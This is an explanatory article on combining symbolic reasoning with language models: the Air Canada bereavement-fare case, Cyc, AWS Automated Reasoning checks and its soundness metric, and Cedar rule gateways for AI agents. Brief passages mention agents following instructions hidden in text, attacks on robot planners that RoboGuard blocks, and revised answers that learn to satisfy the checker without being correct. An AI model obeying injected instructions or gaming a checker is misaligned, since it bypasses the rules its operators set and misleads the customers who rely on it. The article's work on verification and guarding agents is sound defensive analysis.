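# Combining symbolic AI with language models to check and govern what they do

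## What symbolic and generative AI are, and the case for combining them

Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules in a formal language, so a person can inspect each step and a computer can repeat it. Generative AI produces new text, images or code from patterns in large collections of examples. Its best-known form is the language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a symbolic component. One use is to check a language model's output against rules people have written.

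A Canadian small-claims case gives an example of what there is to check. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

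Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unknown whether a language model wrote the answer. A program with an outdated script could have produced the same sentence. Either way, the answer the customer received contradicted the airline's written rule.

### One refund rule in two kinds of program

A rule engine is a program that applies if-then rules to facts. In a rule engine, Air Canada's policy might look like this:

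`for every request r: if travel(r) ended before r arrived, then r is not eligible`

The engine always computes the same result from the same two dates, and it can print the rule and dates it used. But it cannot interpret an email in which a customer explains that the funeral was last week and asks whether they can still get the cheaper fare. A person or another program has to turn that email into dates first.

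A language model handles the email easily, misspellings included, and can answer it in French with condolences. But its training rewards likely text, and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes the output of such models as plausible but not necessarily correct. A sentence that offers a 90-day window reads as naturally as one that refuses it. A good current model with the policy in its input will usually pick the right one, but the method itself doesn't guarantee it.

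Moffatt's case is also difficult for the rule engine, because the dates leave it unclear whether the travel had ended when the request arrived. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto on 12 November, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and flew home on 18 November. If the rule applies to each ticket separately, the request came too late for the outbound flight but in time for the return. If it applies to the whole journey, the request came in time for both. The tribunal did not need to settle this, and the full policy may well do so. A rule engine would return either result with equal certainty, depending on which reading its programmer encoded. A mismatch between the meaning of a text and its formal version is a translation error.

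The engine can at least be relied on to do arithmetic correctly. Rivers lists fares of $794.98 and $845.38 and gives their total as $1,630.36. The correct total is $1,640.36, so the award seems to be ten dollars short.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | A program that decides whether logical statements can all be true together, or whether one follows from others | It finds that "this request is eligible" contradicts the refund rule and the two dates |
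| Ontology | A formal vocabulary for a domain, with its classes, relations and rules | "Every bereavement fare is a fare, and every fare belongs to one ticket" |
| Knowledge graph | Facts stored as links between named things, often under an ontology | Ticket 1 → departs from → Vancouver |
| Proof assistant | A program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language | Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof that two even numbers have an even sum only if no step is missing |
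| Autoformalization | Translation by a model from ordinary language into a formal language | "No refunds after travel" becomes the rule above |
| Soundness | A checker never approves what does not follow from its rules and facts | No request passes that the rule excludes |
| Completeness | A checker can approve everything that does follow | No request that satisfies the rules stays undecided |
| Precision | The share of approved items that are truly correct | 50 answers approved, 48 of them correct: 96% |
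| Recall | The share of truly correct items that the checker approves | 80 correct answers, 48 of them approved: 60% |

A mathematician can prove that a checker is sound or complete, whereas precision and recall are measured on a sample and don't guarantee that the checker will judge the next item correctly. Some papers use "soundness" for a measured rate, which can confuse readers.

Even a proved guarantee depends on the premises being true. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Barua, 2026) gives the standard example of a reasoner that derives "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal". If someone had entered a false rule about humans, the reasoner would have derived its consequences in the same way. Some rules in symbolic systems are also not meant to be strictly true. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that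 learns rules from a biomedical knowledge graph, for instance that a drug which targets a gene associated with a symptom is likely to treat that symptom. Anyone can read the rule and see which facts triggered it, but it is still a guess about medicine.

### Writing knowledge by hand

The first commercial symbolic programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. In the 1970s, logic programming gave such rules an exact meaning. A programmer could write "B if A1 and A2", and the computer would treat it as "to prove B, prove A1 and then A2". The programming language Prolog works this way. These systems reasoned well about the knowledge people had encoded but failed on anything else. Encoding that knowledge was slow, and the difficulty is usually called the knowledge engineering bottleneck, the term Barua uses.

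Doug Lenat spent four decades working on that bottleneck. His company, Cycorp, wrote common sense into a system called Cyc, one statement at a time. Its staff took ordinary sentences and asked what a reader must already know to understand them. For example, if somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads. If the word were "roof" instead, "its" would refer to the barn, because barns have roofs. An engineer would generalize "horses have heads" to "animals have heads" before entering it. By 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written assertions, which Lenat and Marcus estimated had taken 2,000 person-years of work.

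Cyc needed a logic rich enough to express statements about other people's hopes and beliefs, but reasoning in rich logics is slow. Cycorp therefore built more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation. Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle attempt any question. Lenat recounts in a footnote that over a million queries in a row had passed from the specialised reasoners to the prover and timed out, so the team had switched it off about ten years earlier. This made Cyc slightly faster, but meant that it no longer attempted completeness.

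Most of Cyc's knowledge is true only by default, so its proofs can reach false conclusions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of working out whether a parent is smiling while watching a daughter take her first step. Cyc has rules that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy and that happy people smile. The engine assumes that the parent is not smiling, combines the rules step by step until it reaches a contradiction, and so rejects the assumption. Each step is logically valid and anyone can read the trace, but the result is only a strong argument, since some parents do not smile. The risk of error also grows with the number of rules used. If ten rules each held 95% of the time, independently of one another, a conclusion that needed all ten would be safe only about 60% of the time.

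Stephen Wolfram, who built a large computational knowledge system of his own, never managed to use Cyc. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he still calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that mainly showed how much the world requires besides logic.

Meanwhile, others were combining logic with neural networks. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted their designs by which part feeds or contains the other. In one type, which includes language models, a network alone turns input symbols into output symbols. In another, a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, searches a tree of moves and uses a network to judge positions. A network can also convert raw input into symbols for a separate reasoner, or engineers can compile rules into the network. In Kautz's last type, the network contains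 a symbolic reasoner and calls it when needed. Most checkers of language model output use the design in which a network feeds a reasoner. Kautz has since moved towards tools. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes the aim as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools, and lists a 2025 paper by Kautz titled "Tools Are All You Need".

Lenat's last paper was the one with Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of purely neural AI. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, recalls that one of Lenat's final emails urged him to get it out as soon as possible. It sets out 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, among them explaining an answer down to its sources and withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives, and then proposes five ways to combine Cyc with a language model:

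- Cyc could test a model's statements and reject false ones.
- It could generate millions or billions of common-sense sentences for training, including facts too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.
- The model could translate English into CycL, Cyc's formal language, and so ease the bottleneck.
- Cyc could derive new consequences from a conversation and hand them to the model to phrase.
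- Cyc could supply the explanation and the sources behind an answer.

The evidence for these proposals was thin. For the last one, Lenat and Marcus cite a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc searched for causal chains that might explain statistical links between mutations and diseases, but the project didn't use a language model. For translation, they give a single trial. Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to put into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed them at first, but on inspection, the formula had the date touching the object, several predicates had the wrong name or number of arguments, and "you" had disappeared. A syntax checker would catch the malformed predicates, but it would accept a well-formed formula that left out "you". Later models translate far better but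 still make that kind of error.

### The audit argument

Companies that deploy AI can already be audited against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or follow the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that such standards verify that risk-management processes exist but do not check individual decisions. They call this the audit gap. An airline's chatbot could have a named owner, a risk register and scheduled reviews, and still offer refunds that the airline's policy excludes.

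Guo and colleagues want three technical capabilities to close the gap. Verification is the ability to prove formally that a system obeys a stated rule, ideally for every possible input. Traceability is a record of the reasoning that led to a decision. The computation itself has to produce this record, because explanations fitted to a model afterwards may not match what it computed. Correction is the ability to change behaviour without retraining the network. For the refund rule, a symbolic checker can supply all three. It compares each proposed answer with the rule and logs the rule and the dates, and if the airline decides to allow 30 days, an employee edits one line. Someone does have to make such edits, because Guo and colleagues warn that rules and knowledge graphs go out of date, and a traceable answer can then rest on a repealed regulation.

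Their evidence comes from a search of three sources for work published between January 2020 and January 2026. The search returned 195 records, or 191 without duplicates. Of these, 150 met their criteria, including 119 from Google Scholar. To qualify, a study had to propose or evaluate a neurosymbolic design for at least one of the three capabilities, in a high-stakes field such as healthcare, finance or autonomous systems. The collection can show what people have built, but not whether neurosymbolic auditing beats other kinds of auditing, because studies of those were not eligible.

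The survey also overstates some results. It says that SELP, a planner for robots, never generates unsafe plans, but it reports safety rates of 95.2% in drone navigation and 93.6% in tabletop manipulation. SELP translates instructions into temporal logic, which expresses the order of events, and blocks any next word that would violate the resulting formula. This blocking can guarantee only that a plan satisfies the formula, and the translation into formulas was correct 98% of the time.

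### Where the formal part acts

Reviewers have sorted these systems in several ways. *Advancing Symbolic Integration in Large Language Models* (Rani, Mishra and Thakker, 2025) covers 177 studies and groups them partly by the stage at which the symbols enter, from pre-training to use. Guo and colleagues distinguish methods that act before, during and after the model generates text. The guarantee covers only what the formal part examines, so it helps an auditor to ask exactly what that is.

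Symbolic AI may be applied during training. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, turn rules into a penalty that grows when the network's output violates them. This pushes the network towards following the rules, but Belle and Marcus (2026) point out in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that a network may still violate them after training, and that some networks learn a different property from the one their designers intended.

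Acting on inputs means giving the model facts from a knowledge graph before it answers. A reader can then trace the answer to a source, but the model can still ignore or contradict those facts.

Checks on outputs are stricter. Some apply as the model writes each word. Graph-constrained reasoning, for example, lets the model write only reasoning paths that exist in a knowledge graph. Guo and colleagues report no invented reasoning steps with this method, against 33% for a comparison system. The method rules out such steps by design, but it doesn't ensure that the graph is correct or that the chosen path answers the question. Other checks apply to the finished text. Prenosil and colleagues, whose 2025 study the survey describes, used GPT-4 with a rule-based expert system to extract data from medical scan reports. The combined system reached an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of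 1.00 in deciding which patients belonged in a study, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone.

When a model acts as an agent, sending commands to other software or to a robot, the check can run before each command is executed. RoboGuard, a guard for robots that run on language models, adapts general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and then applies temporal logic to the plan. Under attacks meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, it reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to 2.5%.

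Some rules can only be checked against a whole log. For example, "Issue no refund before an identity check" concerns the order of two events, neither of which breaks the rule alone. Checking becomes harder with several agents. Guo and colleagues note that a property that holds for each agent may not hold for the group, and that nobody has a general method for tracing an outcome back through many agents to its cause.

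Chiatti and colleagues offer a finer way to compare designs, using four scales they call RAIL, for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching in a network to formal logic, and assurances run from systems that need outside validation to systems verified by design. Interfacing concerns the form in which people and programs exchange information, from the number vectors inside a network to symbols with an exact meaning. Learning runs from none at all, as in a classical expert system, to continual learning in which the knowledge itself changes. A refund checker that used a language model to read the email and a solver to apply the rule would score high on reasoning only because of the solver. This is a weakness of placing whole systems on a scale, because readers can learn little from the strongest part's score about the step where the language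 model turned the email into a pair of dates.

### The case against

Cyc's history is also an argument against combining the two approaches. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in a 2019 essay that methods which build in human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that exploit more computing power, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language models fit this pattern. Cyc's hand-written common sense took 2,000 person-years, and Lenat and Marcus concede that models trained on raw text overtook it in everyday conversation. A combined system also costs more to build and maintain, and William Regli of the University of Maryland, quoted in Scientific American, likens it to a "two-headed beast".

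Belle and Marcus reply that larger models will not be enough, and cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and at following exact procedures. This part of their case is now much weaker, because current models reason far better than the ones in those studies. A reply that does not depend on the models being weak seems sounder. Even if a model answers 999 out of 1,000 questions correctly, an airline still has to find the wrong answer. A refund checker needs only one short rule, which the airline had to write anyway, rather than a broad understanding of the world, and an outsider can repeat the check without trusting the model.

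The second objection is that formal rules cover little of what people care about, and Belle and Marcus largely agree. They deny that neurosymbolic AI is a "magic bullet" for trustworthiness, since some harms are hard to quantify and so formal rules don't cover them. In Moffatt's case, for example, the tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada took reasonable care and whether it was reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot. A rule about dates can't settle either question, though checking the chatbot's 90-day answer against the airline's own policy page could have stopped it before anyone relied on it.

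## Amazon's check of chatbot answers against written policy

Since August 2025 Amazon has sold Automated Reasoning checks, the kind of check that Air Canada's chatbot lacked. The tool is part of Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out language models. A business uploads a policy document, and the tool turns it into logical rules and compares each chatbot answer with them. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

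*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the check. Nearly all of them work at AWS, and they ran the tests themselves. They report a figure above 99%, but it doesn't measure accuracy in the usual sense.

### Turning a document into rules

The first stage happens once per document, before any customer asks a question. An and colleagues illustrate it with the price list of an invented park. Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone with a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of their final admission with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and credits are sold in packs of five. For anyone who uses credits, the discount is capped at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

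A program splits such a document into passages, and a language model looks in each passage for statements it can formalize. It writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that handle arithmetic as well as logic. The low-season price becomes:

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

The operator comes first in each bracket, so the line means "if it is low season, then the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee". Each name is a variable with a type (true or false, a number, or one option from a list) and a description in English. The variables and rules together form a policy model.

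When the language model writes malformed SMT-LIB, the program sends back the error so the model can try again. The program also merges variables from different passages if they seem to mean the same thing, and renames variables that share a name but have different meanings. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

An expert on the policy can then check the result, though Amazon makes this optional. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. The expert can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English. Fixed templates produce the English sentences, so no language model can garble them. The expert can also write test questions with their expected verdicts, or ask the solver to generate cases. In *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS demonstrates case generation with a mortgage policy. The tool proposes a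 scenario, and the user marks whether the actual policy allows it.

The English descriptions are important because language models later use them to match customers' words to variables. The AWS documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a variable called `tenureMonths`. If its description reads only "How long the employee has worked", the models may fail to turn "2 years" into 24.

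### Turning an answer into a verdict

The second stage runs every time the chatbot answers. A language model reads the question and answer, then writes down the premises (the facts of the customer's case) and the conclusion. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion is that the visitor can enter.

Three language models do this translation separately, and a solver compares the results. It compares meanings, so it treats "at least 50" and "not less than 50" as the same premise. Each pair of premises and conclusion gets a confidence score, which is the share of the translations that imply it. If the conclusion is that the visitor can enter in two translations and that the visitor cannot in the third, the first pair scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, the tool gives a definite verdict only on pairs that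 all three translations support.

Small changes in wording can alter the result of this step. In *The cure?* (2025), the consultancy tecRacer tested the tool on an invented insurer of mythical creatures that covers up to 50 zombies. In one run, the tool marked as valid the answer that a client with 51 zombies is not covered. In another run, with "held" instead of "hold" in the question, it marked the translation as ambiguous.

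From here on, no language model takes part. The solver checks whether the conclusion could be true, and whether it could be false, given the policy model and the premises. The verdict is Valid if the conclusion can only be true, Invalid if it can only be false, and Satisfiable if it could be either. If it can be neither, the premises contradict the policy and the verdict is Impossible. This case needs its own verdict because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so any chatbot answer would otherwise count as Valid. Three further verdicts cover text that the tool could not translate reliably or at all.

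| Verdict | When the tool returns it | Example for the park |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | "A low-season ticket costs $37.50 before discounts and tax" |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "A low-season ticket costs $45 before discounts and tax" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "A senior with $35.40 can't get in during the low season" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "You are paying the whole fee with credits, so you can come in" |
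| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "Yes, they get the discount", after a question about a senior and a child |
| NoTranslations | No variable fits the text | "The café is excellent" |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too large to process | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |

A Valid verdict comes with the rules that prove the conclusion, and an auditor can repeat the proof with other software. But the verdict covers only what the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if the policy has no variable for fake notes. The tool lists the text it could not translate but does not block answers, so the company using it needs its own software to decide whether to send an answer, revise it or pass it to a person.

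### A senior with $35.40

In the worked example, a senior with a budget of $35.40 asks whether they can visit the park in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." The obvious calculation supports it, but buying 15 credits changes the result:

| Step | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
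| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits and $23.125 in cash, or $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The credits raise the fee, but the visitor covers $15 of it for $9 and gets in with six cents left. No other number of credits works, because ten would leave the visitor short and twenty would exceed half the fee.

The tool returned Satisfiable, with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and another in which they don't. An and colleagues also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer, and both approved it. Each worked out the $35.75 correctly but dismissed credits because of the smaller discount, without doing the second calculation. A current model may well do better than these older ones, but the solver will always consider the credits because they are in the rules.

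The solver's result depends on the policy model's interpretation of the price list. The policy model taxes the money the visitor spends. If the park taxed the admission fee instead, the fee with credits would come to $41.94 and the visitor would need $35.94 in all, so the chatbot's "No" would be correct. Agreement among three translations of the question would not reveal this problem, because all three use the same rules. An expert vetting these rules would also have reason to ask why the variable for the final fee includes tax in one printed scenario ($35.75) but not in the other ($38.125).

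### The test on British government policies

To measure how often the tool errs, An and colleagues adapted *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), a set of questions that UK residents wrote about British government policies on official web pages. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. For example, Ann's husband has died and she wants to know if she can get help with the funeral costs. She can, if she is arranging a funeral in the UK.

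Amazon's team took 391 questions on 59 documents and made wrong answers from right ones by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory answers. Ann's answer, for example, could become a plain "yes", which leaves out a condition, or "no, if you're arranging a funeral in the UK". The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 563 items, of which 377 are correct. A checker should approve none of the other 186 ("wrong" answers, for short): 112 Invalid answers, 56 Satisfiable ones, 4 Impossible ones and 14 to questions that the documents don't answer. Using policy models that nobody had vetted, the team ran every item three times because language models' output varies between runs, which gave 1,689 decisions.

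The tool approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers and 10 of the 558 wrong ones. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it approved, was 1.8%. Precision was 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was a mistake, and recall was 14.9%. An and colleagues put most weight on a figure they call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that were false approvals. With 10 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, soundness was 99.4%.

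They ran the same test on other kinds of checker. One was an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, used alone or in a panel of three. Another, SelfCheckGPT, samples several answers from a model and looks for inconsistencies. Two more, both from 2023, are forerunners of Amazon's tool.

In the first of these, Logic-LM, a language model translates a problem into logic, a solver works out the result, and a final step puts it into words. If the solver returns an error message, the model uses it to repair the formula. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) reported an average gain of 18.4% over models that reasoned step by step in words. It also stated that the method's reasoning is reliable only if the translation is correct.

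The other forerunner, LINC, translates each problem ten times with one model, has a theorem prover decide each version, and takes a majority vote over the results. Amazon's tool instead compares the translations themselves. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested LINC with GPT-4 on 182 logic puzzles. When it answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for step-by-step reasoning in words. But it correctly answered only 60% of the puzzles whose answer was "true" or "false", against 75% for step-by-step reasoning.

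This seems to be because translations omit facts more often than they add made-up ones. In one puzzle, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The model recorded that Harry had read it but left out that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. Amazon's tool probably rejects many correct answers for the same reason, since one missing fact can leave a true conclusion unproved.

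| Checker | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | "Soundness" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's tool, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
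| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| Rejecting everything (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 100% | none | 0% |
| Approving everything (calculated) | 558 | 1,131 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% |

On real policy documents, LINC failed to produce a usable formula in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, and Logic-LM failed in 1,149. The test counts each failure as a rejection, which helps their soundness scores. Olausson and colleagues had predicted trouble with longer texts. Their puzzles contained about five premises each, whereas the government pages average well over a thousand words or word fragments. Amazon's tool, which translates the document once, in advance, failed only five times.

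The LLM judges are a more serious challenge. With a single translation, Amazon's tool did about as well as the panel of three judges, so most of its lead in soundness comes from requiring several translations to agree. One judge with extended thinking approved 622 correct answers, nearly four times as many as the tool, and its precision was only 1.7 percentage points lower. The tool made just ten false approvals, so a gap that small could be due to chance. The judge approved 8.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.8% for the tool, but the test didn't include a panel of judges that all used extended thinking. It therefore doesn't show whether logic beats an equally cautious language model. However, a judge can't supply a proof that someone else can repeat, which may matter more to an auditor than a few points of precision.

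*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives clearer evidence for dividing the work between a language model and a solver. It describes a system that checks contracts against a company's policies, in which a model extracts the facts and a solver applies the rule. The system's F1 score on contracts that broke a policy was 30.8 points higher than that of the best method using only a language model. But spelling out the policy more explicitly raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% even before the solver was added. An and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the judges the extracted rules instead of the original document. False approvals fell from 26 to 18, though correct approvals also fell, from 304 to 259. Some of the benefit of these systems may come from writing the rules out clearly.

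Triple translation cut false approvals in the test from 27 to 10. If all 27 had come from independent errors in translating the answers, three language models would almost never have made the same error, and no false approvals should have remained. Since ten did, either the language models make some of the same mistakes or the errors lie in the unvetted policy models.

### What the 99% measures

Amazon's soundness is a measured rate, unlike soundness in logic, and a checker can raise it by approving fewer answers. A checker that rejects every answer scores 100%. The team's target was 99%, which permits 16 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, so a checker could meet it by approving 16 wrong answers and no correct ones.

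The soundness figure also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If 99% of a chatbot's answers were correct, a company could approve all of them without checking and reach 99% soundness. For the same reason, high soundness does not imply a low false positive rate. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a checker could approve a fifth of those and still score 99%. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) wrote that soundness above 99% indicated "a near-zero false positive rate". The later version of the abstract lists the two as separate results.

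The product claim is further from the data. AWS neither defined accuracy nor named a test in its 2025 announcement, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure of up to 99% and adds "provable assurance". Most readers would take accuracy at detecting correct responses to mean that the tool recognises nearly all correct answers, but on ConditionalQA-logic it recognised 14.9% of them. Its accuracy in the textbook sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%. Of the tool's results on this test, only soundness came near 99%. AWS may have meant another test, perhaps with vetted policies, and "up to" allows for much lower results.

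AWS's promise of proof holds for the solver, but not for the language models that translate the text. In the preview notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS wrote that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy", but it acknowledges in its documentation that the translation step "may contain errors".

An and colleagues defend soundness as a metric because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Precision instead measures how far to trust an approval once the tool has given it. The researchers accept that soundness rewards a checker for abstaining, so they also report recall. They argue that low recall means "more deferrals, not more failures", because a rejected answer goes back to the chatbot for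 revision or on to a member of staff.

For a bank whose chatbot might promise somebody an interest-free loan, this is a reasonable trade. But the tool passes few answers, and in the test it sent back 89% of them. A manager who wants staff to stop reading the approved answers also needs to know the precision, which would probably be higher in practice than in the test, where a third of the answers were wrong by design. If 5% were wrong and the tool's error rates stayed the same, about one approval in 160 would be a mistake, compared with one answer in 20 without the tool. The error rates might not stay the same, because the team made its wrong answers by mechanical edits, and An and colleagues acknowledge that these may not resemble the errors language models make in practice.

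### Revising answers and vetting rules

The argument about deferrals depends on what happens to an answer after the tool rejects it. An and colleagues collected customer policies from six businesses, had people vet the rules, and had a language model revise rejected answers using the tool's feedback. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the two scenarios show which condition the model omitted. Within five rounds, 69% of Satisfiable answers became Valid, compared with 25% of ambiguous answers and none of the Impossible ones.

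The tool itself decided which revised answers counted as Valid, so the rise shows that a model can learn to satisfy the checker, which doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct. On ConditionalQA-logic, the team also had other checkers judge the answers. After ten rounds, the tool approved 23.6% of the answers, up from 10.5%. The reported soundness implies that a panel of LLM judges rejected roughly four in ten of those approvals, though the panel is strict and must have been wrong about some of them. The tool did better than the panel on the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. It approved one revised answer, whereas the panel approved nine when it both supplied the feedback and decided which answers to approve.

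Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because of the three translations, so checking a first answer and three revisions would add 20 seconds to a minute to the customer's wait. The tool can't start until the answer is complete, so the chatbot can't display its text as it writes.

Vetting the rules improves matters at the source. In a case study, An and colleagues formalized the refund policy of the airline Ryanair and tested it on 62 statements and answers, first as the tool had produced it and then after a person had revised it:

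| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| "Soundness" | 96.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 84.6% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

The revision took several hours of work. These numbers are small, and even a checker that approved one wrong answer in ten would have a 15% chance of approving none of the 18. Only about a third of the tests were new to the vetted policy, because the team had run some of the others while revising it. The increase in recall is still encouraging, although the vetted version approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

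An error in the rules drawn from Ryanair's document shows how vetting works. The document begins with a general rule that passengers who didn't travel get no refund if the flight operated. Much later it lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to let board. The language model turned both passages into rules without linking them. For a passenger denied boarding, one rule denied a refund and the other granted it, so the tool returned Impossible and named both rules. A person could then add the exception to the general rule.

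Some problems had no correct translation because the policy itself was unclear. Ryanair offers a possible refund when a departure is delayed by at least five hours, but its document doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Nor does it make clear what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, an Amazon vice president and one of the paper's co-authors, lists getting people to agree on rules and their interpretation among the biggest challenges, alongside translation itself. He recalls that Amazon staff had the same difficulty when they tried to settle exactly what AWS's own policies meant. People who write their rules directly in a formal language such as Cedar, Amazon's language for software permissions, have to choose an interpretation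 straight away.

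## Permissions for AI agents written in the Cedar language

Amazon designed Cedar for writing rules about what each user may do in a piece of software. Rules that software can execute and enforce are usually called policy-as-code. Companies now also use Cedar for AI agents, which act by calling tools, such as a function that issues refunds. A tool call consists of named fields and values, so an engine can apply the rules to it directly, whereas Amazon's check on chatbot answers must first translate each answer into logic for a solver. Errors can still occur when someone translates a company's wishes into Cedar.

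A language model can't pay out money itself; it writes a request that other software carries out. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, puts a gateway between the model and that software. AWS opened the gateway's rule engine to all customers in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway intercepts each call and describes it in four parts: the principal (who is asking, according to a login token), the action (which tool), the resource (in AgentCore, the gateway itself) and the context (the inputs to the tool). The engine then allows or denies the call.

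AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, because it can't reliably tell commands from data and may follow instructions hidden in text it reads. A system prompt that forbids large refunds works only if the model follows it. The gateway can block those refunds even if the model ignores the prompt, but it controls only the calls that pass through it.

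### One rule and two calls

In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a user called John may process small refunds. Without the full names and a check that the username exists, the rule is:

`permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)`
`when { principal.getTag("username") == "John" && context.input.amount < 500 };`

Suppose John has logged in and the agent requests one refund of $120 and another of $650:

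| Step | $120 | $650 |
|---|---|---|
| Does any "forbid" rule match? | No | No |
| Is the action `process_refund`? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the username John? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount below 500? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Allow | Deny, because no "permit" rule matches |

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The order of the rules doesn't matter. Even if a customer talks the model into offering $650, the customer can't get it through this tool.

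AgentCore logs every decision. It also has a log-only mode, described in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, which records the decisions the rules would have produced but blocks nothing. If the rules would always deny a tool, the gateway leaves it off the agent's list of tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), rules can also use the results of filters for malicious instructions and sensitive data. Such a rule is exact, but the filter may misclassify the text.

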